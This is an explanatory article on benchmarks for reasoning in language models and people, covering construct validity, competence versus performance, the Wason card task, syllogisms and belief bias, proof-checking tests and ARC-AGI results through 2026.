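# Measuring reasoning, analysis and planning in language models and humans

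## What a test of reasoning measures

A test of reasoning is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, from which researchers infer how well a person or machine draws conclusions. Psychologists build such tests for people out of number series, syllogisms and analogies. Machine learning researchers now give similar tasks to language models and describe the results in the same words. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that people understand "reasons well" as they would if it described a colleague. They then expect the model to have the abilities that usually accompany good reasoning in humans, such as broad knowledge or a strong memory. The score alone does not show whether the model has them.

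### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer questions and to act. It handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training in writing out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces intermediate text T and an answer A. A typical test scores only the answer, A.

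A benchmark is a fixed or generated set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The model is usually tested inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use during a test. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic model, meaning one that can act by running code or searching the web, as a language model plus a harness.

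In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) favour testing the whole system rather than the model alone, partly because developers often do not disclose how a system's components fit together. They concede that the same model then counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness, which is like calling a person more intelligent for using a calculator. A harness can also change what a test measures. If it lets a system search the internet, questions about historical events no longer measure the system's memory.

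### Four words and their disputed borders

Reasoning, broadly defined, is drawing conclusions from information. Analysis is finding the parts of something and the relations between them. Synthesis is combining separate pieces of knowledge, and planning is finding actions that lead from a given state to a goal. A traveller with a railway timetable may do all four within a minute by working out which columns apply to weekdays (analysis), concluding that no train runs on Sunday (reasoning), combining the timetable with a friend's message about the ferry (synthesis), and choosing a sequence of connections (planning). The example suggests that the four are hard to separate because a single task can involve all of them.

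Researchers define reasoning more or less broadly. Burnell and colleagues define it as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, explicitly include probabilistic, causal and analogical inference. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses an even broader definition, which covers decisions as well as conclusions and includes both formal reasoning, the rule-based handling of symbols, and informal reasoning, the intuitive judgement of everyday life. A snap judgement distorted by bias is a reasoning failure under this last definition, but may not count as reasoning at all under a strictly logical one.

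Schemes differ even more on where planning belongs. Burnell and colleagues list it separately from reasoning, under executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. Fang and colleagues also separate the two, and their planning category ranges from framing a problem to revising the plan as events unfold. But in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities that Freiesleben recommends as a starting point, multistep search problems are one kind of reasoning task. A model that plans badly would therefore score lower on reasoning under that theory but not under the other two schemes.

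Neither the DeepMind scheme nor that of Fang and colleagues gives analysis or synthesis its own main category. The terms are more familiar from education, where Benjamin Bloom's 1956 taxonomy of learning objectives placed both above remembering and understanding. Research attention is also uneven. Fang and colleagues used language models to label 15,934 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 21.3% studied reasoning directly and 13.5% studied planning and decision-making. About two thirds of the reasoning papers dealt with deduction.

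Researchers also disagree about whether "reasoning" refers to a process or a format of output. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) observes that ordinary definitions describe a process of thinking about something logically and systematically, whereas papers on language models increasingly use the word for text that looks like worked steps. Højer argues that models do not meet the ordinary definition. A model assigns probabilities to the next token based on a limited stretch of preceding text, and it is trained to match the text it learned from. This procedure does not require it to treat two logically equivalent questions alike.

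This shows that training doesn't guarantee logical consistency, but not that nothing logical happens inside the model. A description of inputs and output probabilities doesn't specify the computation that connects them, and a theorem-proving program with limited memory would fit the same description. Burnell and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining each ability by what a system can accomplish, regardless of how. Testing a system's answers is appropriate under that definition, but if "reasoning" means a process, the answers are only indirect evidence of it.

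### Defining a capacity by its test

One way to settle the dispute over words is to define a concept by how it is measured. The American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this in 1927. His laboratory had produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so it was unclear what a claim about such a pressure could mean. He answered, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are, strictly, two concepts. Psychologists adopted the idea enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding.

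An operational definition defines a capacity by the procedure that measures it. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers often evaluate reasoning in language models in roughly this way, by checking whether a model can keep up a coherent chain of inference or revise a conclusion when new evidence arrives. With such a definition, two laboratories that disagree about what reasoning is can still agree on what percentage of a set of problems a model solved.

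The main objection to defining reasoning as the score on a certain set of problems is that it leaves no way to ask whether those problems measure reasoning. If the answers leaked and a model memorized them, its reasoning would have improved by this definition. Almost nobody would accept that, which shows that people mean something more by "reasoning" than a test score. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a separate worry, that science would end up with a separate concept for every method of measurement. Applied to language models, this would mean a different kind of reasoning for every benchmark.

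Later psychologists kept operational definitions but dropped the claim that they capture a concept's whole meaning. They treated a procedure as a provisional indicator of a construct, which is a capacity that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its designers say it measures, and theories differ on what establishes it. Bridgman's caution still applies in one respect, because two tests labelled "reasoning" may not measure the same thing and researchers have to check whether they do.

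Benchmark designers often don't show that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These shares are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper.

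### Competence and performance

If a capacity is distinct from success on a test, a subject can have it and still fail. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point about language in 1965 when he distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. In testing, performance is what a subject does on the test, and competence is the ability the test is meant to reveal.

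Researchers now apply the distinction to models. Van Duijn and colleagues compare a child who fails a test because the wording is confusing with a model that assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one but cannot reply in the required format. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the well-known failure of language models to count the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, in which case the failure resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning.

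The opposite error is to infer competence from success. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this error in relation to moral judgement: competence commonly explains good performance in people, but a model's acceptable answers to moral questions do not show that it has the understanding that would normally produce them. The same caution applies to logic puzzles when a model could have reached the answer by a method that people seldom use.

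Admirers of a model can use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away any failure, and sceptics can use it to explain away any success. Talk of hidden competence is useful when someone identifies the obstacle, removes it and finds that the answers improve. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead define competence over a whole family of problems under one rule, and require correct answers at every size and in every equivalent wording. A single failure shows that this condition isn't met, but no finite number of successes can prove that it is, so on this approach a claim of competence always goes beyond the data.

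### From a word to a claim

Getting from the word "reasoning" to a statement about a model takes six steps. A short problem illustrates them: *A shop has 5 boxes with 12 pencils in each. It sells 17 pencils. How many pencils are left?* The answer is 43. GSM8K, the benchmark that Bean and colleagues use as an illustration, consists of grade-school math problems like this one.

| Step | What it involves | In the pencil problem |
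|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capacity of interest | Multi-step mathematical reasoning |
| Task | Problems that should call on it | A set of grade-school word problems |
| Presentation | Wording, instructions, format, tools | English text, a request for a number only, no calculator |
| Response | What the subject produces | "43" |
| Score | A rule that turns responses into numbers | 1 for "43", 0 for anything else, then an average over all problems |
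| Inference | The claim that someone draws | "This model can reason through several steps" |

Something can go wrong at each step, including the choice of task. Bean and colleagues point out that exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a benchmark that reuses their questions will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A model may also answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so the AI company Anthropic runs several attempts, or trials, at each task. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

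Scoring a numeric answer such as "43" leaves little room for error, but open-ended tasks are harder to score. Anthropic describes an attempt that failed its evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

### How a subject arrives at 43, or misses it

The designers intend the subject to infer the answer by working out that 5 boxes of 12 hold 60 pencils, then subtracting 17 to get 43. But a model's training data may have included the problem and its answer, in which case the model may simply reproduce the number. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data.

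A subject could also get 43 through a surface shortcut. In school problems "each" often signals multiplication and "left" signals subtraction, so combining the numbers in the order of those cues gives the answer without representing any boxes or pencils. Jiang and Zhai identify a shortcut in their own test, which describes a line of people one neighbouring pair at a time ("Amy is in front of Bob") and then asks about the two people at the ends. If Amy is at the front, any one sentence that mentions her settles the question, because she is always described as in front. Even with 1,024 people, the subject doesn't need to chain together more than a thousand pairs. They also cite a 2025 finding by Chung and colleagues that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored higher on two logic benchmarks when prompted to avoid logical reasoning.

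Finally, the subject may guess. A blind guess will seldom produce the answer 43, but 40% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use multiple choice for at least some items. If a subject solves a share *p* of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, the expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4, so a score of 70% corresponds to solving 60% of the questions. The formula assumes that guesses are random, and a model's guesses may not be. On one version of the line-up test, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct in half the cases.

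Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. The subject may lack an ability, but it is not obvious which one. Fang and colleagues note that failure on a reasoning task can reflect limits of memory or attention, or a failure to coordinate them with reasoning. The subject may also have misread the question and reported how many pencils the shop had at the start, or written "forty-three" when the scoring program accepts only digits. About four in five benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues rely at least partly on exact matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format.

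A subject may also fail because the test leaves no room for intermediate steps. Reasoning models depend on writing these steps out, so demanding an immediate number hampers them much as a ban on scratch paper would hamper a person doing a long sum. Jiang and Zhai gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same line-up problems at several settings of reasoning effort. It got 77.1% right with no written reasoning, 97.7% at low effort, with about a thousand tokens of working per problem, and 99.9% at high effort. The 77.1% score alone would have been a poor guide to whether the model could apply the rule. Written reasoning did not prevent every failure, however. In a separate set of problems involving 2,048 people and a different arrangement of the text, accuracy at high effort was 94% on one wording and 65% on an equivalent one.

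Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by testing separately the skills a problem requires. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring skills such as format-following on their own and letting a model retry when only the format was wrong. For the pencil problem, that could mean asking for 5 × 12 alone, or for a bare number in digits. Such checks help explain failures, but they are less useful for detecting correct answers that come from memory or shortcuts. To detect those, researchers have to alter the problem and see whether the answers change as they should.

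## Tests of deduction

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Logicians call such an argument valid, whatever its subject and whether or not its premises are true. Test designers can therefore use logic, rather than expert opinion, to determine the correct answers. They can also change a problem's subject matter while keeping its logical form. If the answers then change, the form cannot explain the difference. Psychologists used this method on people for decades before anyone used it on language models.

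### The four-card problem

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the most famous deduction test in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The participant hears the rule *if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other*. They then have to pick exactly the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four.

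Only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. The participant therefore has to turn the D card, which might not have a 3 on its back, and the 7 card, which might have a D. People tend to overlook the 7 card. The F card doesn't matter, because the rule only covers cards with a D. The 3 card doesn't need to be turned either, though it looks relevant, because the rule allows any letter on its back.

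In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments and calculated how often people made each of four common choices. Their "everyday" rules concern things like destinations and means of transport, and their social rules, which psychologists call deontic, concern what people must or may do.

| Cards chosen (or their equivalents) | Arbitrary rule | Everyday rule | Social rule |
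|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

These percentages overstate success because they leave out everyone who didn't make one of the four common choices. In one large experiment that Ragni and colleagues use as an illustration, 20 of 351 participants chose the two correct cards, which is 6% of all participants but 9% of those who made one of those four choices. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual success rate with arbitrary rules below 10%.

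A typical social rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card represents a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the four cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most participants check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to D and 7. The drinking rule also changes the question, because participants accept the rule and look for people who may be breaking it instead of deciding whether the rule is true, as they do with letters and numbers. The everyday rules keep the original question and produce a much smaller improvement, from 19% to 29%. Much of the increase to 64% may therefore come from the new question rather than the familiar setting.

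Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of why the arbitrary version is so hard. Wason suspected that people look for evidence that confirms the rule. The psychologist Jonathan Evans proposed instead that people pick the cards the rule mentions, which is known as matching bias. Adding a "not" to the rule distinguishes the two explanations. If the rule is that a card with a D does *not* have a 3, the correct choice is D and 3, because a D with a 3 would break the rule. As Abe and colleagues explain, people still tend to choose the cards the rule mentions. People who do this answer the negated version correctly, even though they may have ignored the "not".

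### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, usually about how three categories overlap. Because its conclusion can be believable or not, and can follow from the premises or not, researchers can vary belief and logic separately. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, illustrate the four combinations:

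| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form, so anyone who rejects the one about mice should also reject the one about roses. But many people accept the rose argument because roses really are flowers. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the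 time. Participants also rejected some valid arguments whose conclusions they didn't believe, though this effect was weaker.

### The same problems for people and models

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues tested whether content affects language models in the same way as it affects people. They gave people and models the same three kinds of problem, and wrote new items to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. The simplest task was a one-step inference, such as choosing whether puddles are bigger or smaller than seas if seas are bigger than puddles. The others were syllogisms and four-card problems. Each task included items that fitted common knowledge, items that conflicted with it or used arbitrary rules, and items that used made-up words.

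The researchers recruited 625 people in Britain, each of whom answered one problem of each kind. After people did poorly on the cards, the researchers recruited another 360 and offered them a £0.50 bonus for a correct card choice. The models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all of which are now obsolete. Both people and models had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one-in-six chance of being right.

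Nearly everyone and every model did well on the one-step inferences, and content had no significant effect on accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models did better when belief and logic agreed. The study's regression estimates imply that Chinchilla judged 75% of syllogisms correctly when they agreed and 44% when they conflicted, while the medium-sized PaLM 2 judged 85% and 27% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so this PaLM 2 model was apparently judging many arguments by whether their conclusions were believable.

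Most people got the card problems wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better than chance. The bonus made no clear difference. The regression estimates imply that the slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, solved about 38% of the problems with realistic rules and 16% of those with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they too did better with realistic rules, although for two of the five the difference was only marginally significant. When they made mistakes, people often chose the two cards that matched the rule, while models more often chose a card to which the rule did not apply, like the F.

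The models' absolute scores depended heavily on how the researchers extracted an answer. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer, after correcting for how likely the model was to give that answer regardless of the problem. Without this correction, the largest PaLM 2 scored above 75% on every type of card problem, but several models called every syllogism valid. The advantage for realistic or believable content persisted in the models whose answers varied, so it is better supported than any single accuracy figure.

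Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance. Models may copy human errors from their training text. Alternatively, people and models may both learn to rely on content because most of what they encounter is believable, so relying on it usually helps. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Results for newer models

Belief bias has almost disappeared in some later models. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with made-up words, and asked whether each conclusion followed. Six models scored above 95%, led by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. The researchers measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agreed minus accuracy when they conflicted. The bias averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was below 2 points in the four most accurate models.

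The higher figures are harder to interpret. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a measured bias of 28 points, but it accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. Poddar and colleagues grouped made-up conclusions with unbelievable ones, so valid arguments make up 58 of the 78 items where logic and belief conflict but only 18 of the 82 where they agree. A model with the same acceptance rates that was unaffected by believability would score about 87% when logic and belief agreed and 57% when they conflicted, close to the reported 86.3% and 58.3%. Qwen's apparent belief bias therefore reflects almost entirely its reluctance to call any argument valid.

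The content of the rule still affects how well models do on the card problem. Abe and colleagues gave nine models 80 problems with social rules, such as that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, and 80 with arbitrary rules. To solve a problem, a model had to select all the correct cards and no others. Without examples to learn from, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all of the social problems and 70% of the arbitrary ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 98.8% of the social problems and 60% of the arbitrary ones. All four reasoning models they tested did better on social rules, by 25 to 45 percentage points. These are open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

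Each part of the "if" sentence contained a "not" in half the rules, so Abe and colleagues could test for matching bias, the tendency to choose cards that the rule mentions. They found it mostly in models without reasoning training. With social rules, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B always chose the card that contradicted the second part of the rule when the rule mentioned that card, but only 47.5% of the time when it did not. The larger gpt-oss model chose it every time in both cases. With arbitrary rules, that model still almost always picked the two necessary cards, and it lost marks mainly by picking extra ones.

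### A wrong answer or a different question

Turning extra cards is a mistake only under one reading of the rule. In everyday speech, "if" sometimes means "if and only if". A parent who says "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" usually means there will be no television otherwise. Someone who reads Wason's rule this way should turn all four cards, because an F with a 3 would break the rule too.

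In *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008), the cognitive scientist Keith Stenning and the logician Michiel van Lambalgen built a general theory around such cases. They distinguish reasoning *to* an interpretation, working out what a problem is about and which logic suits it, from reasoning *from* an interpretation, drawing conclusions once that is settled. They illustrate the first process with a story that begins with a butcher, a baker and a candlestick maker. Most readers assume that these are three people. If a logic puzzle states only that some woman is a baker and some woman is a butcher, readers are more willing to consider that the two may be the same woman. Neither conclusion is an error, although the sentences are similar.

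On this account, people who fail the card problem are mostly struggling to work out what the experimenter means. Wason instead compared their answers to the belief that the earth is flat and called them "miniature prejudices". His view rests on the assumption that one set of logical rules applies to everybody in all circumstances, so that any departure from it is irrational. Stenning and van Lambalgen reply that classical logic also rests on assumptions, such as that every statement is either true or false, which suit mathematics but not every conversation.

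Their main evidence comes from talking participants through the task and then changing the instructions to remove the difficulties that came up. They report that this greatly increased the number of classically correct answers. If people lacked the ability to reason from the rule, clearer instructions should not have helped so much. A generous interpreter could excuse any answer by inventing a suitable reading afterwards, but that objection doesn't apply when a researcher predicts that a certain change of wording will remove a certain error and then tests it. People usually accept the standard answer once someone explains it, which counts somewhat against their account, though the explanation may clarify the question as much as the logic.

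Another defence of the common answers keeps the usual reading but assumes a different goal. *Optimal data selection* treats participants as investigators who want to learn as much as possible about whether a rule holds in general. The most frequent card choices are then rational by the standards of Bayesian statistics, which deals with how evidence should change degrees of belief. Suppose someone wants to know whether a rare species of mushroom glows in the dark. Examining a few glowing things would be more useful than examining thousands of things that don't glow, even though only those could include a counterexample. This reasoning is less persuasive when there are only four cards and the instructions limit the rule to them.

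The choice of standard affects how researchers should score models. Anyone who takes classical validity as the standard can mark every departure as an error and treat sensitivity to content as a defect. A 2026 competition on syllogisms did exactly this. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes, the organisers calculated

Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability influences a system's answers. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, while a content effect of 1 divides the score by about 1.7. This is reasonable for software that checks formal arguments. It would be a poor way to score an assistant that has to work out what people mean from incomplete statements, because such an assistant needs background knowledge.

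If interpretation comes before deduction, researchers should state the intended reading or find out which one the model adopted before they mark its conclusion. For the card problem, they could specify that the rule concerns only these four cards and that "if" does not mean "if and only if". An error under those instructions would be better evidence of faulty deduction. Comparing answers to two wordings is not enough, because a changed answer could come from interpretation or deduction. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this about their ordering problems.

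A model's score can depend heavily on the answer key. Poddar and colleagues marked the same responses against two keys, one based on whether the conclusion was valid and the other on whether it was believable. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% on the first and 51.7% on the second. The instructions had asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, so a model that followed them would necessarily do badly on the second key. The researchers took the lower score as a sign that models struggle to judge plausibility, but it is not evidence of that weakness.

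### Checking the proof instead of the answer

Researchers can avoid most disputes about wording by using symbols instead of ordinary sentences. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, May 2026) does this in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which a model has to write proofs, find errors in them or restore missing parts. Most tasks use a simple notation for natural deduction, a system in which each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. A short prompt is enough to explain the notation.

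For example, to prove "not A" from the premises "if A then B" and "not B", one temporarily assumes A, derives B from the first premise, notes that this contradicts the second, and concludes that A is false. The same steps explain why the 7 card matters in Wason's problem. It has no 3, so if the rule is true, it can't have a D on the other side. Writing the proof requires a model to justify every line, whereas a model that only has to judge whether "not A" follows would be right half the time by guessing.

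A computer program checks the proofs, so the score does not depend on a human or another model judging whether an argument sounds convincing. A very strict program would reject a good proof because of a misplaced symbol, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker tolerates minor slips in notation and identifies the first serious error. Using it, they found that leading models often had a sound plan for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out.

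The tasks also separate models that score similarly on other tests. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems marked by final answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and the Chinese model DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5%. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 94% and 49% respectively. On a harder one, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and its smaller o4-mini scored 6%. The tasks include challenge problems that none of the 24 models tested could solve when the paper appeared.

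Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that these low scores reflect reasoning more directly than scores on other tests do, because the symbols don't stand for anything a model could know about. They also kept the problems short and avoided puzzles that a standard algorithm can solve. Using meaningless symbols removes belief bias, but not all effects of learning. Models can encounter natural deduction in textbooks, and a person who has never studied it would fail the proof-writing tasks even if they reason well about beer and drinking ages.

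Models often contradicted themselves, writing proofs with an invalid step and then correctly rejecting the same step when the researchers presented it separately. Even the best models did this, including on tasks where their overall scores were high. Ignorance of the rule can't fully explain such errors, so they look more like failures of performance than of competence.

Proof checking also provides a standard that does not depend on how well people do. On the competition problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics questions, o4-mini scored about 22%, slightly above the average of 19% for teams of human mathematicians. The model looks strong in that comparison, but the result would change with a different group of mathematicians. In ProofGrid, where a proof is either valid or not, the same model was consistently in the bottom half. However, a score based on correctness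 alone doesn't show whether the problems are hard for anyone else. For example, gpt-oss-120b's score of 70% on arbitrary card rules means that it got three in ten simple problems wrong, but most people score far lower.

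## Tests of abstraction from few examples

In a deduction problem, the solver receives a rule and works out what follows from it. Other tests show the solver a few cases, and the solver has to infer a rule that explains them and apply it to a new case. Inferring the rule is called induction. It can go wrong even when the solver makes no mistake, because any set of cases fits more than one rule. The series 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. Logic alone can't determine the right answer, so test designers have to decide which rule a good solver should find.

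### Matrices and letter strings

The best-known test of this kind for people is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938. In a typical problem, geometric figures fill all but the last cell of a three-by-three grid. The figures change regularly along the rows and columns, for example by rotating or gaining a line, and the participant chooses the figure that completes the pattern. Psychologists use the matrices to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge.

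Letter-string analogies use the alphabet instead of shapes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed them in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? The expected answer is ijkm, because the last letter moves forward by one. But other rules also fit the example. "Replace the last letter with e" gives ijke, and "replace every d with e" leaves ijkl unchanged.

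Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave both kinds of problem to people and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They replaced the figures in the matrices with digits so that the model could read them. GPT-3 outscored people on the matrices and beat their average on most types of letter string. People's scores on the letter strings varied widely, so the average is a loose standard. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that Webb and colleagues relied on intuition to decide which answers were correct, but use the same answer key themselves.

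### The dispute over altered alphabets

Critics suspected that GPT-3 did well because its training data contained similar puzzles. Damian Hodel and Jevin West in 2023, and Lewis and Mitchell in 2024, tested this by shuffling the alphabet. One shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, so the letter after k is w. If xylk changes to xylw, then tnjr should change to tnjq. A harder version moves the last letter forward by two places, so that xylk becomes xylb and tnjr becomes tnja. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these problems than with the ordinary alphabet, and the critics concluded that the models' earlier success depended on familiar material.

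Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that some of their original problems were too unusual to have been online. One kind required carrying a pattern over from letters to words, as in "pqr is to pqs as cold, cool, warm is to what?" They also argued that shuffling the alphabet adds a new difficulty, because finding the letter after r requires a model to locate r in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting through lists.

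To test this explanation, they compared about 200 people with ordinary GPT-4 and with a version that could write and run code. Ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse than people, but the version with code did about as well. It used the code only to find the positions of letters, without being told to. About 46% of GPT-4's errors were answers that followed a valid but less abstract rule, such as ijke in the example above, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

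However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The researchers told the ordinary version to give only its answer, whereas the other usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show how much. Simple copying of known puzzles is an unlikely explanation, since the shuffled problems were new. The critics' result is still evidence about robustness, because changing the alphabet caused GPT-4 trouble, while people could handle the change without a computer.

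### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

A high score on a familiar kind of problem may reflect practice more than intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) criticizes AI testing in general for this reason. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat a person who learned the rules last month, but the person may be better at learning new games.

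The AI researcher François Chollet therefore proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less experience is more intelligent. The definition also accounts for the range of tasks a system can learn and how much they differ from what it has already met.

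Chollet put this idea into practice with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a simple task in which every input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output.

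The puzzles require no language or specialist facts. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only "core knowledge" that children usually acquire before age four, such as the idea of an object and elementary arithmetic. Each task follows a different rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

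Some of the tasks are secret so that developers can't train systems on the answers. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version that came out in 2025, has 120 private tasks for final competition scores and 120 semi-private ones for testing commercial models. The semi-private tasks are less secure because the testers have to send them to the companies' servers. The designers kept a task in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two members of the public solved it. Between two and ten people attempted each task, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

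An ARC score measures intelligence, as Chollet defines it, only indirectly. It records how many new puzzles a system solves, but not how much knowledge and practice it needed beforehand. A company can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and some appear to have done so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a different objection, that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

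### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The winning program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. In 2024 the best entry used a language model that continued to train on each puzzle's examples during the test, and it reached about 54% (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Later that year, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. The o3 test used different tasks from the competition, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is too large for the difference in tasks to explain. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

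Scores fell again with ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 competition winner solved 24% of its private tasks, for about $0.20 of computing per task. Scores have since risen quickly. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the competitions, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and about 94% on ARC-AGI-2.

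The competition has tighter conditions, with no internet access, limited computing power and a target of 85% on the private tasks (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed this target in the results of December 4, 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The foundation has also introduced ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver explores interactive environments.

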